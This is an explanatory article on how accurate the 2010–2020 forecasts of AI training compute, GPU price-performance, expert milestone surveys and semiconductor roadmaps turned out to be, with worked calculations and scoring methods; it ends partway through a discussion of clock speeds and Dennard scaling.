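# How accurate were the AI hardware and progress forecasts of 2010–2020?

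## What was forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Between 2010 and 2020, a few research groups, companies and foundations published numerical forecasts about artificial intelligence. They estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how much computation developers would use to train the largest AI systems, what that training would cost, and in what year AI would be able to do particular things, from folding laundry to every job that people do. Many of the dates have passed, so a reader can now compare those forecasts with what happened.

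The forecasters worked for different audiences. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace co-founded, gathered evidence on the timing and effects of human-level AI for researchers, philanthropists and policymakers. It kept records of hardware prices, and its staff and several academics ran the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which asked machine-learning researchers to predict dates for AI progress. Academics later repeated the survey with a similar group for *Forecasting AI Progress*. The AI company OpenAI measured the growth of computation in AI training in *AI and compute* (2018). Based on that growth, it suggested that governments consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of that research was becoming expensive.

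Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted dates to guide its grants on AI risk. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra released a draft report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, collected probabilities from volunteers and scored them. Chip-industry bodies published engineering roadmaps for their members.

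### One training run and its units

AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts photographs into categories, is small enough to work through by hand. Its developers trained it for between five and six days on two graphics cards (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. Each of the two cards could manage at most 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed that the program kept them about 33% busy:

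2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That total is AlexNet's training compute. OpenAI also estimated it a second way, by counting the operations in the program. The developers showed the network 1.2 million images 90 times each. Each showing took about 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs. OpenAI doubled that figure to count the multiplications and additions separately, then tripled it to include the part of training in which the network adjusts itself. The result was 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (the rounded inputs here multiply out to slightly more). The two methods agree closely for AlexNet, though OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three across its whole data set.

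Numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, complicates any count of operations. Chips can do more operations per second in formats with fewer bits, such as FP16 (16 bits) rather than FP32 (32 bits). OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation whatever its precision, so part of a rise in FLOP can come from developers switching to shorter numbers. Price-performance, the hardware speed that a dollar buys, usually in FLOP/s per dollar after inflation, also varies with precision, so two forecasters can correctly give different figures for the same chip.

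Algorithmic efficiency rises as programs improve, meaning that developers need less training compute to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 a program could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, which would reduce the total above to roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, would have made each operation about 11 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Hernandez and Brown stress that the two gains multiply, so matching AlexNet would have become some 480 times cheaper. Forecasters combine training compute and algorithmic efficiency in one number called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

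### Growth rates and the errors they produce

Almost all of the hardware forecasts assume steady exponential growth, and they express it in several ways. If a quantity doubles every T years, then:

- growth factor per year = 2^(1/T)
- time to grow tenfold = 3.32 × T

The 3.32 is the number of doublings in a factor of ten. For a falling quantity such as a price, T is the halving time and the same formulas give the rate of the fall. Some rates from the period, converted:

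| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, from 2012 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | 11 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years |
| Moore's law | 2 years | 1.4-fold | 6.6 years |
| Processor benchmark score per dollar, 2006–2020 | 4.7 years | 1.16-fold | about 16 years |

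The first two rows come from OpenAI and from Hernandez and Brown. The last comes from AI Impacts, which gave its trend as both 16% a year and a tenfold gain in roughly 16 years.

The size of a forecast's error depends on the gap between two such rates and on the time that has gone by. It is easiest to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

error in orders of magnitude = (forecast rate − actual rate) × years

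with both rates in orders of magnitude per year. Suppose a forecaster expects the price of computing to fall tenfold every 4 years, and in fact it falls tenfold every 12 years. The rates are 0.25 and 0.083. After 12 years the forecast has the price down 1,000-fold and the real fall is 10-fold. The error is (0.25 − 0.083) × 12, or two orders of magnitude. A calculation that cost $1,000 at the start should cost $1 on the forecast, and it costs $100.

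After one year the same forecast is off by a factor of only 1.5, which ordinary scatter in chip prices could hide. After four years it is off by a factor of 4.6. An error in the starting level, by contrast, stays the same size, so a forecaster who starts with a figure three times too high is off by half an order of magnitude in both the first year and the twelfth. The rate therefore matters far more than the starting point in long forecasts.

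Errors can also cancel. Training compute depends on how much a developer spends and how much computation each dollar buys, so a forecaster who is too optimistic about prices and too cautious about spending may get training compute almost exactly right. Checking only the final number would miss both errors.

### Measuring a trend and forecasting it

A growth rate taken from past data is a measurement, which another researcher can check immediately by repeating the count. It becomes a forecast when someone extends it to future years. The best-known number of the decade, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, began as a measurement of training runs since 2012. OpenAI added an outlook so cautious that very few outcomes could have proved it wrong. It listed reasons for the trend to continue, such as new AI chips and companies' ability to buy more of them, and said that cost would eventually limit growth.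 It warned against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but also wrote that past trends were "not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue".

Other people extended the trend. Two months later, Carey (2018) did so in *Interpreting AI compute trends* to ask when experiments would become unaffordable. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser used the same doubling time to project training costs in *AI and Compute*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Both were conditional projections, made partly to find out when the trend would have to break. AI Impacts was similarly careful on the price pages listed under its *Hardware and AI Timelines*, writing that graphics-card prices had fallen at rates that "would yield" a tenfold drop over a given number of years.

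A fair check judges a measured rate separately from any extrapolation of it. It compares the measured rate with the best data for the years that the researchers measured, and attributes the error of an extrapolation to whoever relied on it. The simple extrapolation is worth computing even if nobody endorsed it, because it is a natural baseline that a more elaborate forecast should outperform.

### Scoring probabilities and dates

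A price forecast gives a quantity, and the formula above measures its error. Forecasts about events usually give a probability, and for these the standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, graded his own predictions this way in Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*. Three of them make a short example:

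| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 |
| AI well above human level at the video game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| AI well above human level at a set of 3D maze games | 60% | True | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |

The average Brier score is 0.22. Perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33, as Levermore (2023) notes in a review of the 2016 expert survey. The average is slightly better than answering 50% to everything only because of the first question, which Brundage called a "freebie". Without it, the average is 0.325, about what random picking gives. A Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were, and the clearest way to find out is to have several people answer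 the same ones.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had this problem in view when he proposed the measure. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, scored ten forecasts of rain at 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double those on the modern scale.)

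He also wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. A forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if she says 80%, and a worse score of 0.20 if she says 100%. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper. The logarithmic score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes as the basis of all its scores, is also proper, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong.

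Forecasts can also be checked for calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, and her 20% predictions about 20% of the time. Checking calibration can show whether someone is systematically overconfident, which a single average cannot. But good calibration is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who says 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Brier pointed out that forecasts near 0% and 100% are the most useful, provided they prove correct. Checking calibration also requires many forecasts. When Levermore sorted the 32 milestones of the 2016 survey by probability, only one fell in the 90% group.

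Scoring a date forecast requires converting it into a probability. The 2016 survey asked researchers how many years would pass before each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The scorer picks a checking date and finds the probability the forecast implied for it. For writing good Python code, the median answers were 3, 10 and 20 years, and Levermore checked at 5.5 years. He rounded down to the nearest stated probability, 10%. Since he judged that AI had reached the milestone, the squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.81. A straight line between the 3-year and 10-year answers gives 24% at 5.5 years and a squared gap of 0.57. The two scores differ only because of the scorer's convention. If forecasters supply a full probability curve over dates or quantities, as they do on Metaculus, the scorer can avoid the rounding by using the height of the curve at the true answer.

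Questions of the form "will this happen before 2030?", which include most questions about AI milestones, can resolve early only as Yes. If forecasters are scored on their average over the days a question stays open, they can gain by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the forecast later, because the early days make up more of the average if the event happens soon. Metaculus removes this incentive by scoring the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zeros.

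### What can distort a score

Vague wording is the most obvious obstacle to scoring a forecast. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a study for Open Philanthropy, compares old forecasts. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. Another, from 1964, predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but gave no level of accuracy. AI forecasters of the 2010s had the same problem even when they tried to be exact. Brundage gave a 70% probability to "impressive" progress in transfer learning, the reuse of what a system learned on one task for another, and then had to ask a specialist whether it had happened, who thought it had not.

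The 2016 survey defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't verify that. Levermore counted only public results and judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a plausible range of 7 to 15.

A subtler problem is that bold predictions become famous, because people remember and repeat them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced several famous early predictions to their sources. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in many jobs. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. Surveys look more cautious. In one from 1972, 42% of computer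 scientists put human-level machines more than 50 years away. AI Impacts (2015) estimated that public statements give earlier dates for human-level AI than surveys do, by less than a decade.

Short-range predictions come due sooner, so they are overrepresented among predictions that have already failed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates this by supposing that in every decade people split evenly between predicting AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. With predictions from 1980, 1990 and 2000, and no such AI by the end of 2010, six of the nine have failed: three 10-year predictions, two 20-year ones and one 30-year one. Anyone who studies only the failures will conclude that forecasters expect AI sooner than they do on average.

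The same filter applies today to forecasts from 2010–2020. A 2016 prediction for 2024 can now be checked, but one for 2056 can be proved wrong before then only if the event happens early. Forecasters learn little while they wait, because long-range questions allow few rounds of predicting, checking and improving, as Sempere (2023) observes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*.

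Often nobody checks whether a forecast came true. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent long-range studies he looked at had apparently never graded their own forecasts, and that most gave no probabilities or baseline. Open Philanthropy does grade its staff's forecasts, but the person who made a prediction usually scores it, and the scored predictions are not a representative sample.

Studies that score forecasts also contain mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet column that Armstrong and Sotala had misread. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Ray Kurzweil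 and I. J. Good, among others, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

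## Forecasts from records of computer prices

The simplest way to forecast the cost of computing is to fit a growth rate to past prices and extend it. In the 2010s many people who made predictions about AI assumed, without collecting prices, that hardware would keep getting cheaper at about its usual rate. Grace explained in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* (2017) that AI Impacts decided to check this assumption because it was so common and could be tested against recent prices.

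### The usual rate

*Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) estimated that computing power per dollar had typically grown tenfold every four years over the previous quarter century. The estimate came from four earlier data sets, which seemed to agree about recent decades. They were not fully independent, however, because two of them drew on the same historical prices, compiled by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Only two had any data after 2002. One of those covered ordinary processors (CPUs), and its curve seemed to drop off sharply in its last few years. The other was a short Wikipedia table with few citations. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to confirm the table's 2015 entry and failed. The hardware in that entry was more than ten times cheaper than any AI Impacts had found itself.

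Over the longer run, FLOP/s per dollar rose tenfold every 7.7 years in the most detailed record. So the evidence for a tenfold gain every four years was weak in the years a forecaster would extrapolate from.

### How AI Impacts built its price series

In April 2015, AI Impacts looked for the cheapest hardware on sale, using measured benchmark speeds, and found a price of about $3 per billion FLOP/s. Its later data put the price below $1 from 2008 onwards. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* now opens with a note that something confusing had happened and that nobody had resolved it. Precision probably explains part of the discrepancy. One of the benchmarks, DGEMM, uses 64-bit numbers (FP64), and some graphics cards are up to 32 times slower at FP64 than at FP32. By November 2017, AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) gave a range from $0.03 to $3 for FP32 or FP64 on graphics cards.

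Measuring how fast prices had fallen recently required cleaner data than the long-run studies had used. A tenfold error hardly matters in a trend that spans fourteen orders of magnitude, but it can hide all the progress in a five-year trend. AI Impacts therefore built two records for its 2017 estimate.

The first came from Wikipedia's lists of graphics cards by Nvidia and AMD, the two leading makers, with launch prices and FP32 speeds. The speeds were theoretical peaks, which manufacturers calculate from a chip's specifications and which real programs rarely reach. AI Impacts assumed that real speeds were a roughly constant fraction of the peaks, so the trend would be the same for both. In this record, the speed per dollar of the best cards had improved by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten years, or tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

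The other record came from Passmark, a company that publishes benchmark scores and prices. AI Impacts used archived copies of Passmark's list of the best-value cards and, for each date, took the card at the 95th percentile of the top 50. It excluded the highest-ranked cards because they came and went between dates, which suggested faulty listings. Performance per dollar in this series doubled every 3.7 years, for a tenfold gain in 12 years.

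So the two records were consistent with each other but not with the four-year rule. Neither showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017, so the slower pace had held throughout the period. AI Impacts acknowledged that it had found conflicting prices, benchmarks that changed under the same name, and many cards with no price. It often noticed a mistake only because a result looked unbelievable, and it warned that the remaining errors would probably be ones that made the results look believable.

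It also dropped its FP64 series, which showed no progress for five years and then got worse. Its reason was that manufacturers were giving up FP64 speed to gain FP32 speed, because few customers needed FP64. This was a good argument, and within a few years it also applied to FP32.

### Three rates for the same chips

In March 2020, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) gave three rates in place of the single one. Asya Bergal, its main author, collected 38,138 prices for 352 cards from Passmark, covering 2011 to early 2020, and removed the cheapest 5% in each short period to filter out small clearance sales. She also tracked launch prices, and she counted operations in FP32, in FP16, and in FP16 fused multiply-adds.

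A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Neural networks consist largely of such steps, and in 2017 Nvidia began building tensor cores into its chips, units that do nothing else. These are the years that each measure would need for a tenfold fall in price:

| Operation counted | Launch prices | Shop prices over time |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 | 17 |
| FP16 | 8 | 10 |
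| FP16 fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 |

AI Impacts preferred the shop prices and rounded the last figure to 5 years. The price of computing on the same cards fell slowly or very fast, depending on the type of arithmetic. AI Impacts suspected that the faster rates came from "catching up", as manufacturers gave FP16 more of each chip's limited space, rather than from faster progress in the underlying technology.

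Most of the caveats in 2020 were about the price data. Passmark was effectively the only source and seemed to cover only three online retailers. It didn't report how many cards were sold, and large companies buying in bulk may have paid different prices. Demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed prices up in 2017, though the FP32 trend was almost the same when data after 2016 was left out. AI Impacts offered $20 to anyone who could find a card that cost less per FLOP/s than its 2017 record of 3 cents per billion FLOP/s, and nobody claimed the money.

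Its confidence interval for the FP32 figure ran from 16.3 to 18.1 years. That interval reflects only the scatter within one data set, and estimates from different data sets turned out to differ by much more.

### Later and larger data sets

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, merged two existing data sets into one covering 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021. It fitted a line through all of them, whereas AI Impacts had followed only the cheapest. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is a tenfold gain in 8.2 years. The biological anchors report had assumed nearly the same doubling time, 2.5 years, in 2020. For the 26 cards that researchers had used in notable machine-learning work, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch thought the difference came partly from laboratories buying better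 cards.

Epoch also fitted a line to the best-value cards of each month, the approach closest to AI Impacts' method, and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.95 years, or rose tenfold in 9.8 years. This is at the fast end of AI Impacts' 2017 range. Much of the apparent conflict between the two groups therefore came from whether they fitted the average card or the best one.

Epoch and AI Impacts still disagreed about FP16. Epoch found a doubling time of about 2.3 years, not significantly different from FP32, and criticized AI Impacts' much faster fused multiply-add rate for relying on nine data points. The criticism was fair, but Epoch's figure probably left out tensor cores, which provided most of the gain. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) later estimated that tensor cores using shorter number formats were on average about 5 times (TF32, a 19-bit format),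 8 times (FP16) and 13 times (INT8, 8-bit whole numbers) as fast as the same chip at ordinary FP32. At the normal pace of progress, those gains would have taken between three and nine years. Epoch now warned that FP32 price-performance was biased against specialized AI chips.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT studied 102 Nvidia datacenter chips released from 2007 to 2025. Datacenters are the large buildings full of servers where most AI training happens. The researchers counted tensor cores wherever a chip had them. FP16 speed per dollar rose 40.8% a year, which meant a tenfold gain took 6.7 years. FP32 speed per dollar rose 31.3% a year, so a tenfold gain took 8.5 years.

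Epoch AI had estimated the gain for leading AI chips at 30% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Epoch's broader range of devices, which included rarely used ones, and to its separate analysis of tensor cores and ordinary cores. The two groups' estimates are close for FP32 per dollar (31% against 30%) but differ by 11 percentage points for FP16.

The MIT figures also have weaknesses. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its top chips, so the researchers had to drop about a third of the chips from the per-dollar analysis. They did not adjust prices for inflation, which makes progress look a little slower. Nvidia had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the researchers used FP32 speeds for earlier chips, and their FP16 trend includes the one-time gain from introducing the format.

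All of these studies give a chip that sold a few hundred units the same weight as one that sold millions. In 2026 Epoch AI weighted chips by sales, dividing the combined speed of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. This measure of speed per dollar rose 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 5.8 years.

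The growth was uneven. Until mid-2024 it was only 6% a year, because most of the money went to one generation of Nvidia chips, the H100 and H200, whose price fell slowly. These chips accounted for about 86% of spending in the last quarter of 2023. After mid-2024, price-performance roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which accounted for almost 80% of spending by the end of 2025. The data cover only twelve quarters and one change of generation, which is little evidence for a long-term rate.

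### One comparison over nine years

Two Nvidia datacenter chips make the disagreement concrete. The P100 came out in 2016 and the GB300 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price after inflation, delivers about 200 times the performance, and is therefore about 37 times as cost-effective. The gain that a rate implies over nine years is 10^(9/T), where T is the number of years for a tenfold gain:

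| Estimate | Years for a tenfold gain | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, the quarter century to 2015 | 4 | 180-fold |
| AI Impacts, 2017, FP32 | 10–16 | 4- to 8-fold |
| AI Impacts, 2020, FP32 | 17 | 3.4-fold |
| AI Impacts, 2020, FP16 | 10 | 8-fold |
| AI Impacts, 2020, FP16 fused multiply-add | 5 | 63-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022, all cards, FP32 | 8.2 | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022, machine-learning cards, FP32 | 6.9 | 20-fold |
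| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 | 8.5 | 12-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 6.7 | 22-fold |

The 2017 rate falls short of the 37-fold gain by a factor of between 5 and 10. It is tempting to conclude that AI Impacts missed a great acceleration, but splitting the gain by type of arithmetic gives a different picture. Epoch AI also publishes speeds for each number format, and the FP16 speed of the P100 comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s, and the last column divides the speed ratio by 5.5:

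| What is counted | P100 | GB300 | Speed ratio | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 9.3 | 80 | 8.6 | 1.6-fold |
| FP16, fastest cores on each chip | 19 | 2,500 | about 130 | 24-fold |
| Epoch's measure, best format on each chip | – | – | about 200 | 37-fold |

FP32 performance per dollar on ordinary cores, the measure AI Impacts used in 2017, grew by a factor of only 1.6 in nine years. The 2017 rate overestimated the improvement for this pair of chips.

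The rise in the second row comes from tensor cores, which multiplied the gain by about 15. Shorter numbers cannot explain it, because the row compares 16-bit speed with 16-bit speed. The last row adds a gain that does come from shorter numbers. Epoch's measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Chips normally work twice as fast on numbers half as long, which leaves the score unchanged, but the newest Nvidia chips more than double their speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, from the same generation as the GB300, at 14,000 trillion FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers. That is 3.1 times as fast, which raises the score by a further factor of about 1.55.

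The rest of the gap involves the kind of chip. AI Impacts followed the cheapest hardware available, mostly consumer graphics cards, and the P100 and GB300 are datacenter products whose prices rose steeply. If we take 5.4, the geometric middle of the 2017 range, the whole gap breaks down like this:

5.4 (forecast) ÷ 3.4 (datacenter chips) × 15 (tensor cores) × 1.55 (4-bit numbers) ≈ 37

The 3.4 is the remaining gap between the forecast and the observed 1.6, so it measures the difference between consumer and datacenter chips only if the forecast was right about consumer cards. That can be tested against later prices. AI Impacts' record for 2017 was 3 cents per billion FLOP/s at FP32. The best value among the AI chips in Epoch AI's 2023 data was a consumer card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX from November 2022, at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over an assumed two-year life, or about 1.5 cents per billion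 FLOP/s. The price therefore took between five and six years to halve, a rate that would give a tenfold fall in a little under 20 years. A cheaper card may exist outside Epoch's data, and the 3-cent figure is heavily rounded, but the comparison gives no sign that consumer card prices began to fall faster.

Using list prices instead of the prices people paid makes less difference. In AI Impacts' 2020 data, over roughly matching periods, the price of computing fell tenfold in 13.5 years when measured by launch prices and in 17 years when measured by shop prices. Over nine years, the two rates lead to results that differ by a factor of about 1.4. Epoch had to mix the two kinds of price, comparing the P100's launch price with an estimate of what buyers paid for the GB300.

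The value of the tensor-core gain depends on how the buyer uses the chip. Someone who trains neural networks in FP16 got 24 times as much peak speed per dollar, while a scientist whose simulation needs ordinary FP32 got almost no improvement in peak speed per dollar from nine years of datacenter chips. Manufacturers can give only so much chip space to matrix multiplication, and numbers already shortened from 32 bits to 4 can't get much shorter. For that reason, Del Sozzo and colleagues reject Huang's law, a rule of thumb that mixes number formats and gives a much faster rate of improvement for AI chips, as a guide to the future.

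Charts for general readers still often use FP32. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses it, with a note that real performance in AI training may be higher than shown.

### What price-performance omits

All of these series divide peak arithmetic speed by the purchase price. A chip reaches its peak only if its memory can supply numbers fast enough. In the MIT data, the speed at which chips exchange data with their memory (memory bandwidth) grew 22.6% a year, against 62.3% for FP16 arithmetic. Per dollar, bandwidth grew only 7.8% a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes about 30 years. After nine years of growth at 22.6% and 62.3%, a chip can perform roughly 12 times as many operations per second for each unit of bandwidth. Epoch AI cites an estimate that training runs achieve between 20% and 70% of peak speed, so a gain in peak FLOP/s per dollar may overstate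 the gain a developer gets.

Leaving out electricity has a small effect in the opposite direction. AI Impacts calculated in 2015 that an Intel processor costing $5,190 would use about $694 of electricity in three years, 13% of its price. The power draw of Nvidia's top datacenter chip rose from about 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. But speed per watt grew faster than speed per dollar, so the electricity cost of each operation fell faster than the hardware cost.

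Networking is harder to ignore, because a large training run spreads a model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's H100 can send and receive 900 gigabytes a second over Nvidia's own links, seven times the rate of the standard connection that consumer cards use. A large developer therefore could not replace H100s with the cheap cards that set the records in AI Impacts' series. In other work, Epoch AI has included some of these costs by dividing the price of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server by eight.

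Purchase prices also include whatever profit the seller can charge. Epoch AI priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, since both mainly use the chips themselves or rent them out. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of that advantage comes from Nvidia's margin rather than better engineering. If a competitor forced Nvidia to cut its margin, price-performance would jump with no change in the technology, and no forecast based on the price series could have predicted it.

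### Which rates were too slow and which too fast

The four-year rate was too fast on every measure here. Even on Epoch's most generous count, the gain from the P100 to the GB300 was 37-fold, whereas that rate implies 180-fold. In 2017 Grace tentatively concluded that progress had slowed, and she was right about FP32 prices.

AI Impacts' FP32 rates did well on the measure they were built from. Judging by the Radeon card, the cheapest consumer hardware kept improving at about the pace of the 2020 estimate (17 years), and the faster end of the 2017 range was too optimistic. The rates were far too pessimistic as predictions of what AI developers would get for their money, because developers had moved to tensor cores and shorter number formats. Epoch's 2022 rate was also too slow for AI chips, but only by a factor of about 3.

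The 2020 estimates for FP16 can be tested against Nvidia's A100, released in May 2020, two months after AI Impacts published. Tensor cores were already a standard feature, so comparing the A100 with the GB300 excludes the jump from introducing them. In Epoch's sales data, the GB300 gives about 3.7 times the A100's performance per dollar, or about 2.4 times without the 4-bit bonus. (Adjusting for inflation between 2020 and 2023, when Epoch's price series starts, would raise both figures a little.) The 10-year rate implies a gain of about 3.2 times over those five years, and the 5-year rate a gain of 10 times. The 10-year rate was therefore close, while the 5-year rate overestimated the gain by a factor of at least two and a half because it extrapolated a one-time change in chip design, as AI Impacts had suspected.

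## Engineering roadmaps and supercomputer projections

In the 2010s, engineers published forecasts for transistors, processors and supercomputers. They based these forecasts on transistor physics, designs for unbuilt machines and chipmakers' factory plans rather than on price records. Most of the target dates have now passed.

### Transistors and clock speeds

Until 2015, chip-industry associations in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States jointly sponsored the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS). Engineers from chipmakers, suppliers and universities surveyed companies, ran simulations and set targets for the next 15 years. The targets were partly forecasts and partly plans, and the 2011 edition acknowledged that companies often treated them as goals to reach ahead of schedule.

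The two dimensions that matter most here are gate length and half-pitch. Gate length is the length of the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires, and it limits how tightly a designer can pack transistors. The table gives the projections for 2023 in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The 2011 figures follow from the yearly rates in the 2011 edition of the ITRS, and the others come from the 2013 edition.

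| For 2023 | 2011 edition | 2013 edition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate length | 8 nm | 8 nm | about 16 nm |
| Half-pitch, logic chips | 8.5 nm | 13 nm | about 12 nm |
| Clock speed | – | 8.1 GHz | 6.0 GHz |

The outcomes are for the most advanced products on sale that year. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading-edge chips, brought its "3-nanometre" process to phones in 2023. The finest wires in that process are about 23 nm apart. The gate length is the figure for that generation in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the ITRS's successor. The clock speed is the peak of an Intel desktop processor.

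The 2011 ITRS edition started its half-pitch forecast from too low a level. It projected 27 nm in 2013 and a halving every six years after that, but the half-pitch of processors had stayed at 40 nm since 2010. ITRS (2013) kept the six-year halving but restarted it from 40 nm, and its projection for a decade ahead was within about 10% of the outcome. Its system-design chapter attributed the slowdown to copper wires, which become more resistive and harder to make as they get thinner, and to layout restrictions that made each new generation less worthwhile.

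The gate-length projection also seems to have started too low. The 2013 table lists 20 nm for the generation that manufacturers called 16 or 14 nm, but gates in phone chips of that generation were about 34 nm long, according to SemiWiki, an industry forum. Other manufacturers' gates were shorter, so this explains only part of the error. The generation names had stopped matching any measurement, so they are poor evidence of progress, but their schedule was fairly accurate. The 2013 edition projected the "7", "5" and "3.5" generations for 2017, 2019 and 2021, and TSMC began volume production of its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes in 2018, 2020 and late 2022.

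Clock speed forecasts have the longest record of failure. The 2001 roadmap projected chips at 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016 (Kahng 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*). The 2011 edition cut the expected growth from 8% a year to 4%, but even that was too high. IBM sold a 5.5 GHz mainframe processor in 2012, and reaching 6.0 GHz in 2023 meant growth of less than 1% a year.

All the clock forecasts ran into the same physics. The power that a transistor uses when switching is proportional to its capacitance, times the square of the voltage, times the clock speed. Suppose that a new generation shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its old size, so that each transistor takes up 0.49 of the area, and that the clock runs 1.43 times as fast:

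- if the voltage also falls to 0.7: 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 ≈ 0.49 of the old power, in 0.49 of the area
- if the voltage stays the same: 0.7 × 1 × 1.43 ≈ 1.0 of the old power, in 0.49 of the area

When supply voltage falls in proportion to transistor size, a chip gets no hotter as its transistors shrink. This is called Dennard scaling, and it lasted until about the 130 nm generation, around 2001. If the voltage stays fixed, each doubling of transistor density doubles the heat from each square millimetre, or raises it 1.4-fold if clock speed does not increase.

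Supply voltage stopped falling because transistors that turn on at a lower voltage leak more current when they are off. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction in the turn-on voltage increases this leakage about tenfold. The 2013 roadmap therefore projected that supply voltage would fall only from 0.86 to 0.71 volts in ten years while gates shrank by more than half, but it still projected faster clocks.

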